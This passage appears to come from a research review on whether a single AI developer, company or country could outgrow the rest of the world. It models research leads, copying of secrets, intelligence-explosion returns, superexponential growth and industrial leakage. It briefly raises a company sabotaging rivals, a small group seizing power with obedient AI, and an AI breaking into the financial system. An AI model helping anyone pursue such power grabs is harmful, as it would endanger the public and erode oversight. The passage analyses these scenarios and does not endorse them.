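The leader does worse if most progress is public. Suppose its private ideas are worth three years of progress at the old pace, when by Kokotajlo's standard it needs a thirty-year lead. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the follower can cover the same distance in 3.6 months and the leader needs a three-year lead, so it still has only a tenth of what it needs. A hundredfold speed-up leaves the same ratio, with a lead of 11 days and a requirement of about 110.

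Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough, but he no longer thought that a project could easily keep such a lead. Part of the original argument may survive if secrets don't escape any faster when research speeds up. In 2019 he had assumed that companies would still employ ordinary people and use much the same internet, so leaks and spying would increase only a little. A project that loses one secret a month can accumulate far more secrets if it makes a hundred discoveries a month than if it makes ten. He later said that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, though he was unsure whether it would make up for leads becoming shorter.

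### What accelerating progress does to a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument about self-improvement. He wrote that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort.

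Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the simplest version of the loop, in which AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, and the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software. Let *E* be all the research effort so far. Software efficiency is then proportional to *E*^*r*, and since the software does the research, effort accumulates at the rate

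d*E*/d*t* = *kE*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *E* takes twice as much research as the previous one, but 2^*r* times as much labour is available to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, they all take the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each takes 41% longer, and progress slows.

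Not all papers define *r* the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures returns in doublings, as here, and finds it unclear from the data whether returns are above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses *r* for the exponent in d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is the AI's capability or efficiency. The threshold is still 1, but other values differ. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, an *r* of 2 measured in doublings is an *r* of 1.5 in Ord's equation.

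Faster progress widens the gap in software quality between two projects on the same path, even though the lead in time between them stays the same. If software doubles once a year, the leader's software is 1.19 times as good as that of a follower three months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 8 times as good, and if it doubles every half month, 64 times as good.

| Lead in time | Software doubles yearly | Software doubles monthly | Software doubles every half month |
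|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The lead in capability therefore grows when *r* is above 1, stays at the same ratio when *r* equals 1, and shrinks when *r* is below 1.

This may be the best mathematical argument for the research claim. If everyone else is three months behind, a project with a tenth of the world's research inputs reaches the ninefold advantage it needs once software doubles about every 29 days. With a six-month lead, a doubling time of 58 days is enough. The project could therefore outpace the rest of the world's AI research even if its lead in time never grew. However, it would have to keep its newest methods secret throughout that lead, and better software would have to produce more research on the same number of chips.

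The time needed to build each new system could also limit how far a leader pulls ahead. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time approaches zero. If a new generation takes three months, a follower three months behind is one generation behind, and its disadvantage depends on how much better each generation is. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can't shorten the generations any further. Ord still lists a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

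Tadepalli's model raises a different difficulty, which applies to the followers. It separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do on tasks it has mastered, from capability, which determines how many kinds of research task it can do. An explosion requires high enough returns on both. If AI can't do some of the tasks, human researchers become the bottleneck, and extra copies of the AI eventually stop helping.

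The followers' larger supply of compute may not make up for weaker models. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the maximum research output of a given human staff almost sixfold. If the leader's AI leaves 10% of tasks to people and the followers' AI leaves 20%, the followers would need about six times as many human researchers to reach the same maximum, however many chips they owned. But the rest of the world probably has more researchers than any one company, and the leader's advantage disappears as soon as the followers' models can do the same tasks.

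### A follower that copies

A follower usually does some research of its own and copies some of the leader's. Gan combines the two in one equation:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The last term is diffusion, which closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month.

In Gan's full model, both sides accelerate as their AI improves. Constant speeds are easier to follow. Let the leader advance at speed *v* and the follower's own research at speed *a*. The gap widens by *v* − *a* each month and diffusion takes back *δ* times the gap, so it settles where the two are equal:

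*G* = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

If progress is measured in months of work at the leader's original pace, the leader makes one month of progress per month. If the follower's own research runs at 40% of that speed and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month, the gap settles at 0.6/0.1, or six months of the leader's progress. The follower then moves as fast as the leader, with 40% of its progress coming from its own research and 60% from copying.

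Now suppose that only the leader speeds up fivefold. The gap settles at (5 − 0.4)/0.1, or 46 months of progress at the old pace, which is nearly eight times the old lead in capability. But the leader now makes that much progress in 9.2 months, so its lead in time has grown by about half. If the follower's own research also speeds up fivefold, the gap settles at 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leader now covers that in six months, so its lead in time is unchanged.

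In general, the lead in time settles at (1 − *a*/*v*)/*δ*. With diffusion at 10% a month, the lead cannot exceed ten months however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader produces more for the follower to copy, which speeds up the follower too.

A lead of less than ten months could still be enough for one project to outgrow the rest of the world's research. If software had been getting twice as good every year, a gap equal to 46 months of progress at that earlier pace would make the leader's software 14 times better. A project with a tenth of the world's inputs needs only a ninefold advantage to match the rest of the world. A leader that started six months ahead would pass that ninefold advantage about 16 months after it sped up.

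This scenario's weak point is its assumption that only the leader speeds up. The follower needs just 3.6 months to reach the level at which the leader accelerated, because copying gets easier as the gap widens. If better AI caused the acceleration, the follower should then accelerate too. The gap would settle at 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader's software would be less than six times better, which is not enough. The leader could stay five times faster for over a year only if its speed came from something followers couldn't get by reaching the same capability, such as far more compute.

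Gan's own figures are more favourable to the leader, since the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed when the two are compared at the same capability and date. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind and needs about 12 months to catch a leader that stops. They depend heavily on the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version, with the 12 months unchanged, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

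How secure a lead is depends partly on how the follower keeps up. In Gan's model, if the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader and didn't need to copy. In the constant-speed version, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps moving at least as fast as the follower's own research. The model therefore mostly predicts that a leader stays ahead, by an amount that depends heavily on copying.

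### If copying becomes harder

A project that expects a takeoff would have good reason to tighten security and stop publishing. The table below uses the speeds from the worked case and varies only the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

| Gap closed each month | Lead before the speed-up | Lead in capability after the leader alone speeds up fivefold | Lead in time after the speed-up |
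|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 23 old months | 4.6 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 46 old months | 9.2 months |
| 5% | 12 months | 92 old months | 18.4 months |
| 2% | 30 months | 230 old months | 46 months |

Halving diffusion doubles every lead in the table. With no diffusion, the leader's lead over the follower keeps growing, by 4.6 old months every month.

But a short takeoff might end before the gap settles. If the follower starts six months behind and the leader alone speeds up fivefold, the gap after one year is 34 old months with diffusion at 10%, 45 with diffusion at 5%, and 61 with none. So in the first year, diffusion at 10% prevents only about half of the widening, and halving diffusion gives the leader about two-fifths of the benefit of perfect secrecy. Halving diffusion in Gan's full model also has a fairly modest effect, raising the time the follower needs to catch a stopped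 leader from 12 months to 14.9.

The equation may also be wrong to assume that a follower always copies more the further behind it is. Bostrom expected a follower to copy less once it fell too far behind, like a racing cyclist who drops too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the leaders. A developer that is years behind may not understand the leader's methods, or may lack the systems needed to use them.

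Suppose that copying can supply at most one old month of progress per month, and that it reaches this maximum when the gap is ten old months. The follower's top speed is then 1.4, so a leader moving at 5 gains 3.6 old months every month for as long as these speeds hold. The ten-month limit on the lead in time no longer applies. A leader can therefore pull away without perfect secrecy if it moves faster than the follower's own research plus the most that the follower can absorb.

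Nobody knows where that limit is, or whether AI would raise it. An AI that can do research might also be good at working out a rival's methods from a few hints. If so, followers could absorb much more than human engineers can.

### When sharing drives the takeoff

In these calculations, copying reduces the leader's lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the leader may need the exchange as much as the followers do. Burtsev's model gives each developer a reproduction number, similar to the *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. This number compares how much an improvement in AI helps to produce further improvements with how much harder those improvements have become. As with *k*, gains multiply when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

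When developers learn from one another, whether progress takes off depends on the reproduction number of the whole network. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gets an effect of 0.5 from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.2, so progress takes off, which neither could achieve alone. If one laboratory stops sharing but continues to learn from the other, it gains a lead, but the combined number falls back to 0.7 and the takeoff ends for both because improvements no longer flow in both directions.

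With many laboratories, the others might keep the takeoff going without the hoarder, which could still benefit from it. A project whose own number is above 1 can sustain its acceleration without anyone else. Hoarding is therefore most attractive to such a project, and risky for one that only appears self-sustaining because of what it learns from outside. Judging by Burtsev's model, these two kinds of project would be hard to tell apart, because a project can progress quickly with a number below 1 and can be above 1 for some time before anyone notices the acceleration.

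If a closed project's reproduction number is above 1, a slight advantage in capability also grows over time, but the time needed to develop each successor limits how quickly. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between an improvement and its effect on later research, an advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much the project spends. Burtsev also shows that the number can fall below 1 again as the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the leader with whatever advantage it had gained by then.

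### Whether small developers catch up

The most optimistic result for followers comes from a model of compute, not of research. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 per model. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective.

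They measured the models by loss, meaning how badly a model predicts text. More compute lowers the loss, but with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling compute removes only about 10% of the loss that a developer can still eliminate. The gap in loss between the two developers therefore widens at first and then closes, peaking after a little over three years at these growth rates. After ten years the leader uses about 340,000 times as much effective compute as the small developer, but the gap in loss is less than half its peak.

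The result depends on the small developer getting every algorithmic improvement that the leader gets. If the leader keeps all of them private and the small developer benefits only from better chips, the same formula gives a peak gap 2.7 times as large, at almost six years. The gap still closes eventually, but a takeoff could be over long before then. Gundlach and colleagues attributed the convergence to both developers' AI models getting close to the limits of predicting human text, so they were also unsure whether the mathematical model applies to AI that learns from its own experience or from data it generates.

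*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by an overlapping group, shows that the choice of measure can determine whether the gap between leader and followers closes. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a maximum, the gap may stay open or grow forever. In chess, for example, a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so nobody needs a supercomputer for that, but a stronger program may continue to beat the one on the phone.

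Small differences in reliability have the same effect. Suppose one AI makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. Their success rates on a single step are almost equal, at 99% and 99.9%, but the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps without a mistake, and the second has the same chance at about 693 steps. If both error rates fall tenfold, the gap in single-step success rates shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to more than 6,000.

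Measures without a maximum are more relevant to local takeoff, because the research and economic claims are about how much a project can produce compared with everyone else, and neither research nor economic output stops at 100%. The meek-models result is more useful for judging whether a particular ability will spread, such as writing a working program or finding a known type of software flaw.

Even if small developers' AI systems matched the leader's in quality, those developers wouldn't equal the leader, because they could run far fewer copies. But a leader with a tenth of the world's compute would lose the productivity advantage it needs to outpace the rest of the world.

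## Growth models in which one economy pulls away

A project that wins the research race would still have to turn its lead into output. Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought covers how an economy might do that, mainly for countries, with an appendix on companies.

Over recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects AI to end this pattern. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, an economy can spend its output on making more labour, which then produces more output. Growth could become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself rises over time.

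Davidson had already made the historical case in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. This loop ended around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since. AI that could replace workers and researchers might restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more of it. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

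### Why the larger economy pulls away

For superexponential growth, the Forethought essay uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − *k*Y₀*t*),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. A larger economy therefore grows faster simply because it is larger.

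Suppose *k* is 0.1, *t* is in years, and two economies start with outputs of 1.0 and 0.8. The larger one initially grows 10% a year and the smaller one 8%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

In year ten the larger economy's output goes to infinity, which no real economy could do. The equation is only useful for the period before growth reaches physical limits.

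The smaller economy follows the same curve 2.5 years later, reaching 1.0 after 2.5 years and 10 after 11.5. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the time lag stays fixed while the gap between the economies grows.

Growth doesn't have to become extremely fast for one economy to pull away. In Davidson's example, the leader starts with 50% more output, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If it stays 14 years ahead and output later doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. It will then be 128 times as large as the other economy and produce more than 99% of their combined output.

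### Trade and the threshold of one half

The equation treats each economy as self-contained, so countries that trade with each other have to be modelled as a single bloc. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while all other countries traded with each other, the rest of the world would start three times as large as the American economy and grow faster. With *k* still at 0.1 and world output starting at 1, the rest of the world would be 21 times as large as the American economy after 12 years, and the American share of world output would have fallen below 5%.

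An economy can therefore outgrow the rest of the world without trading only if it starts with more than half of world output. Davidson also doubts that a smaller economy could reach half by bargaining. Without a trade deal, its share would shrink until it was negligible, so it can't demand much, and the obvious bargain would leave everyone's share unchanged. An economy above half has more bargaining power because it could refuse a deal and still outgrow the rest.

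The United States might pass the threshold during the transition to advanced AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws a similar comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the others.

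However, the British precedent is weak support for an eightfold rise. Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and started from a very low base. Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output.

The threshold of one half also assumes that everyone gets equally good AI at the same time. The leader might instead have a higher *k*, perhaps because its technology is better. By the same equation, an economy with a share *s* of world output gains on the rest whenever its *k* is more than (1 − *s*)/*s* times theirs, the same factor as in the research test. This factor is 3 for an economy with a quarter of world output and 99 for one with a hundredth. A small economy could therefore pull away, but it would need to keep an enormous technological advantage until it had grown large.

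### The cost of leaving

No country makes everything it needs. The essay's equation represents output as a single quantity, but real growth requires roads, robots, solar panels and the machines that make chips, and the know-how for these is spread over many countries. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate much of that know-how itself.

Davidson replies that breaking off trade could still be worthwhile. If the United States had more than half of world output and the break cut every country's output to a third, it would still have more than half. Recovering from a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. Or it could threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms of trade that let it pull ahead.

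The reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. A country with 60% of world output that lost two thirds of it would keep its majority only if the rest of the world lost more than half of its own. Hanson would expect the smaller and more isolated side to lose the most, and a leader just above the threshold might have fewer potential partners inside its borders than there are outside them. The essay doesn't estimate which side would lose more.

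### Followers that copy

The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that other economies could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad.

That would be expensive, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use German machines to build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, and most new manufacturing capacity would end up abroad even though the AI was American. If several AI companies were competing for the German business, the German manufacturers might also keep most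 of the profit.

Each sale would make both companies richer, and the buyer's country would learn something about the technology. A government could in principle charge foreigners for that knowledge, but doing so would take remarkable coordination. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government.

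A company might find this easier than a country, since its managers can refuse sales that would help it now but hurt it later. It could also own factories abroad, which would count toward its share of world output because a project's share depends on what it owns and controls. For a country, what matters is where production happens and who can tax it.

The last objection is that a successful bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of output form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson offers several reasons why people might join anyway, and finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own country from splitting off.

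### Unclaimed resources

A leader that outgrew the world through better technology might not stay ahead. Its growth would stop once it reached the limits of what technology can do, and the others could then catch up. Davidson argues that resources in space could make the lead permanent.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology made the rest usable, and raw materials allowed it, output could rise about a billionfold. Suppose one country produced 90% of world output when this became possible, and took 90% of the solar system's energy. Other countries could later match its technology, but they would still have only a tenth of the energy.

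In that example, space preserves an existing lead but does not create one. It would create a lead only if a country could claim much more than its share, such as over 90% of the solar system for a country with 60% of world output. The first country to arrive may be able to do this, or the leader may persuade others not to resist by promising to respect their sovereignty. But countries that expected to be dominated afterwards would have strong reason to stop it, and Davidson leaves the question open.

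Even overwhelming economic size might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dominating either country. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this. A country so far ahead might eventually develop ways to disable its rivals' weapons, but its size alone wouldn't give it that technology.

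In the 2026 podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This fits the historical doubling time of about 30 years if the leader is further along the same path of development. A country with twice the output only because it has twice as many ordinary factories would not have that lead.

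### The single company

In Davidson's account, a company has to do two things to outgrow the world. The first is to monopolise frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, make rapid progress, and then secure its lead by buying most of the world's compute. Investors might prefer it because its systems were much better, or it might afford to pay more for chips because it could get more out of them. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. If it succeeded, and AI labour came to dwarf human labour, it would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

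The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has $400 trillion of it, or four times world output of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy that much. Even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would leave it far behind, so Davidson's calculation has the company start with $1 trillion of capital that builds more of itself.

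Overtaking the rest of the world takes nine doublings, or nine months at one doubling per month. Davidson expects one doubling per year just after human-level AI, an estimate from *The industrial explosion*. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world takes nine years, a very long time to keep a monopoly on frontier AI.

The outcome changes a lot if the company starts with less than $1 trillion, or if its growth speeds up as its technology improves. In the table below, accelerating growth means that the growth rate doubles each time the company's capital grows eightfold. The rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion throughout, which favours the company.

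| Starting capital | First doubling time | Time to pass $400 trillion at a constant rate | Time with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 year | 8.6 years | 3.7 years |
| $1 trillion | 1 month | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |
| $250 billion | 1 year | 10.6 years | 4.0 years |
| $250 billion | 1 month | 10.6 months | 4.0 months |

A company with a quarter of the starting capital needs only two more doublings, so initial wealth doesn't matter much. Success within a six-month lead depends on cutting the doubling time to about a month and then continuing to shorten it.

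Davidson's later revision makes this more plausible by starting the analysis at a different point. He had originally worried that the rest of the world might reach human-level AI while it still had more physical capital than the company. The rest of the world would then build more machines in its next doubling than the company had ever built, learn more from building them, and so improve faster from then on. But this assumes that machines improve only through manufacturing experience. A company in the middle of a software intelligence explosion might have AI so much smarter than anyone else's that it learned more from each machine.

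Davidson therefore decided that the crucial period begins when the software explosion ends, because only then can rivals catch up and build AI of about the same quality. By that time the company would have far better AI than at the start, and more time to experiment with robots. He thought the company would most plausibly succeed with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and the number of robots doubling monthly at first and then faster. He still thought a company probably wouldn't reach that position, though he was less confident than before.

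The company would also need other businesses to cooperate with it, or at least to sell to it. Existing manufacturers could ask for a large share of the gains, and one with a near-monopoly of its own could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene once a private company began to acquire that much industrial power.

Trade could keep the company below half of world output. If the company split the gains from every transaction equally with its customers and suppliers, its output and the rest of the world's would rise by the same dollar amount. The company could grow much faster in percentage terms while it was small, and its share of world output could approach half but never reach it. To overtake the rest of the world, it would have to take more than half of the gains, which is why the monopoly is so important to the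 argument.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo thought that Davidson had overestimated copying. His retraction had not affected his 2019 claim that secrets may not leak any faster when research speeds up, and he now applied that claim to products as well. If the leading country's economy ran at 100 times the normal speed, its rivals would still need months or years to work out how a new machine had been made, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job doing the research.

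Davidson objected that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should make copying at least that much faster, since the copier has an actual product to study. Kokotajlo agreed, as long as the copier has AI of similar quality. He was imagining one country with superintelligence and the rest with much worse AI.

They then came closer to agreement. Davidson accepted that in a takeoff as steep as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having roughly a thousand times as many researchers, all of them faster and much smarter. He also accepted that German companies using AI six months behind might well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to end eventually, after which everyone would have about equally good AI. If the industrial expansion still had years to go, the followers could catch up during it. Kokotajlo expected the software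 explosion and the industrial expansion to overlap. He thought the leader's factories would already be growing so fast after six months that the leader would own more than half of the capital that mattered.

Kokotajlo went much further than Davidson, claiming that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it began with a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He first imagined Israel with 5% of the world's compute and the United States with more than ten times as much. He then noticed that the United States would probably use its extra chips to catch up quickly. To keep the example, he assumed that the United States would still need six months to catch up, and called the set-up unlikely.

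That correction matters for companies, whose shares of world compute are often in the same range. A follower with ten times the compute may need much less than six months to catch up. If a six-month lead is guaranteed, the argument is much stronger, and Kokotajlo thought a company could pull away too. In his view, it would sell profitable products such as drugs, software and films, use the money to buy raw materials and labour, and keep its best industrial technology for itself. He also called the industrial timeline in *AI 2027* an extremely unconfident guess. Davidson's main remaining doubt was whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after the software explosion.

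### Tasks that stay slow

Many economists doubt that AI would make growth explode, whoever owned it. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu explain the usual reason with an assembly line. Suppose that inventing something requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the line still moves at the speed of the human half. Retraining the displaced workers doubles the staff on the remaining tasks, so progress becomes only twice as fast.

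Matt Clancy added that automation has worked this way for a century. Machines took over loading ships, much factory work and nearly all calculation, while American growth per person stayed at about 2% a year. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), said that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

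Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They call the slow tasks weak links. Everything depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

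where *s* is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less at their preferred value of 0.3. They take mental work that AI could do to be about a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive adds a little under 20% when σ is 0.3 and 50% when it is 0.5. At 0.75, output more than triples.

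The formula also limits what a monopolist of mental work could earn. The rest of the world can already produce today's output without the company, so if outsiders bargained together, they would refuse any deal that left them with less. The company could take at most the increase in output, which would be about 16% of the enlarged world output when σ is 0.3 and a third when it is 0.5. Its share could reach half only if σ were above about 0.63. A company could therefore control nearly all the world's mental work and still receive less than half of world output. Its share could be larger in practice, because outsiders wouldn't bargain as one and the company could invest its earnings in factories.

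Besiroglu was much more optimistic about partial automation, and thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. Some of the disagreement comes from what happens to displaced workers. With σ at 0.3, making three quarters of the economy infinitely productive raises output only 1.8 times if those workers do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining quarter, output rises about sevenfold in a simple economy where people do all the work at first. A hundredfold increase would still require a much higher σ.

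### Whether the slow tasks run out

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads to more tasks over time, including the tasks involved in having new ideas, and growth speeds up for decades at a pace that depends on how quickly machines improve. If the future resembles the history of American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

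Their historical analysis supports the idea that new automation matters more than better machines for old tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. The researchers had no direct record of which tasks were automated when, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it, which they called a "heroic measurement". The speed of change in their two future scenarios is also based on past machines, which people designed. AI that automated tasks faster than the computer industry ever did would be outside the range they considered.

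Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model that possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones on similar grounds, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes.

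Most economists' forecasts are closer to the slow end for now. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median academic economist expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites, is lower still, with AI adding at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years. But these estimates are for an economy in which AI does some jobs, so they are of little use for predicting growth in one where robots can build more robots.

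The slow tasks hurt a project trying to outgrow the world because it has few people of its own. As AI makes mental work abundant, the scarce tasks become the valuable ones, and outsiders have most of the people and machines that do them. But the project doesn't need to automate everything people do, only the work needed to build more factories, robots and power plants. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A self-expanding industry could do without any of these, though rewiring an old building, which is also on their list, would be more of a problem.

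In a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research, while automating research alone might not. A project that only automated AI research could therefore outgrow the rest of the world's research without much changing the world's growth rate, while one that fully automated manufacturing might grow explosively with a smaller research lead.

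Weak links could also give a project power without growth. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can be very harmful when everything else depends on it. An AI superhuman only at software could do enormous harm by breaking into the financial system, even if its owner produced a tiny fraction of the world's output.

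## Studies of how industrial secrets leak and what secrecy costs

Models of a leader and its followers depend on how fast the followers copy, a rate that modellers have mostly had to guess so far. Economists have been trying to measure it in ordinary industries since about 1980 by asking companies how soon rivals heard of their plans, what it cost to imitate a product, and whether secrecy protected their profits. Although these companies made things like drugs, chemicals and machine tools rather than AI, their answers are better evidence than Hanson and Yudkowsky had when they argued about whether companies can keep secrets.

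### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast information about their technology reached competitors. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked leaked at least as quickly, generally reaching rivals within about a year.

If each secret has the same chance of leaking every month, an average delay of a year means about 8% of the remaining secrets leak each month, close to the 10.6% in Gan's model of AI developers. But a rival that knows how a product works still has to make it.

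Delays measured by citations are longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the most common gap between a scientific paper and the papers citing it, which is 3.3 years when both the citing and cited papers come from companies. The gap for the same companies' technology is 4.8 years. These figures are consistent with Mansfield's, because a company must hear of an idea, build on it and publish the result before a citation appears.

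### What it costs to copy

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured how much it costs and how long it takes to imitate a new product. They collected figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, as Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The costs included factories and marketing as well as research.

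Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the innovator had spent, often because the innovator had know-how from years of making similar things. Patents don't reveal this know-how, and outsiders can't easily get it in other ways.

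In Mansfield's study, patents did little to keep imitators out. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The typical patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though by about 30% for drugs. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), based on Swiss firms, also reports that patents tend to make copying slower and more expensive. In two of Mansfield's cases, however, a patent would have made copying easier by disclosing information that the innovator was successfully keeping secret.

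These results allow an estimate of how long an innovator's lead lasts. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and an imitator needs 70% as long, or 2.1 years. An imitator that hears of the project halfway through and starts immediately will finish seven months after the innovator. One that waits for the launch will be 25 months behind, and one that needs another year to learn the details will be 37 months behind. The seven-month estimate is probably too short, because that imitator would have no finished product to study. Even so, the lead depends as much on when the imitator starts as on how fast it copies.

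### Secrecy and lead time as protection

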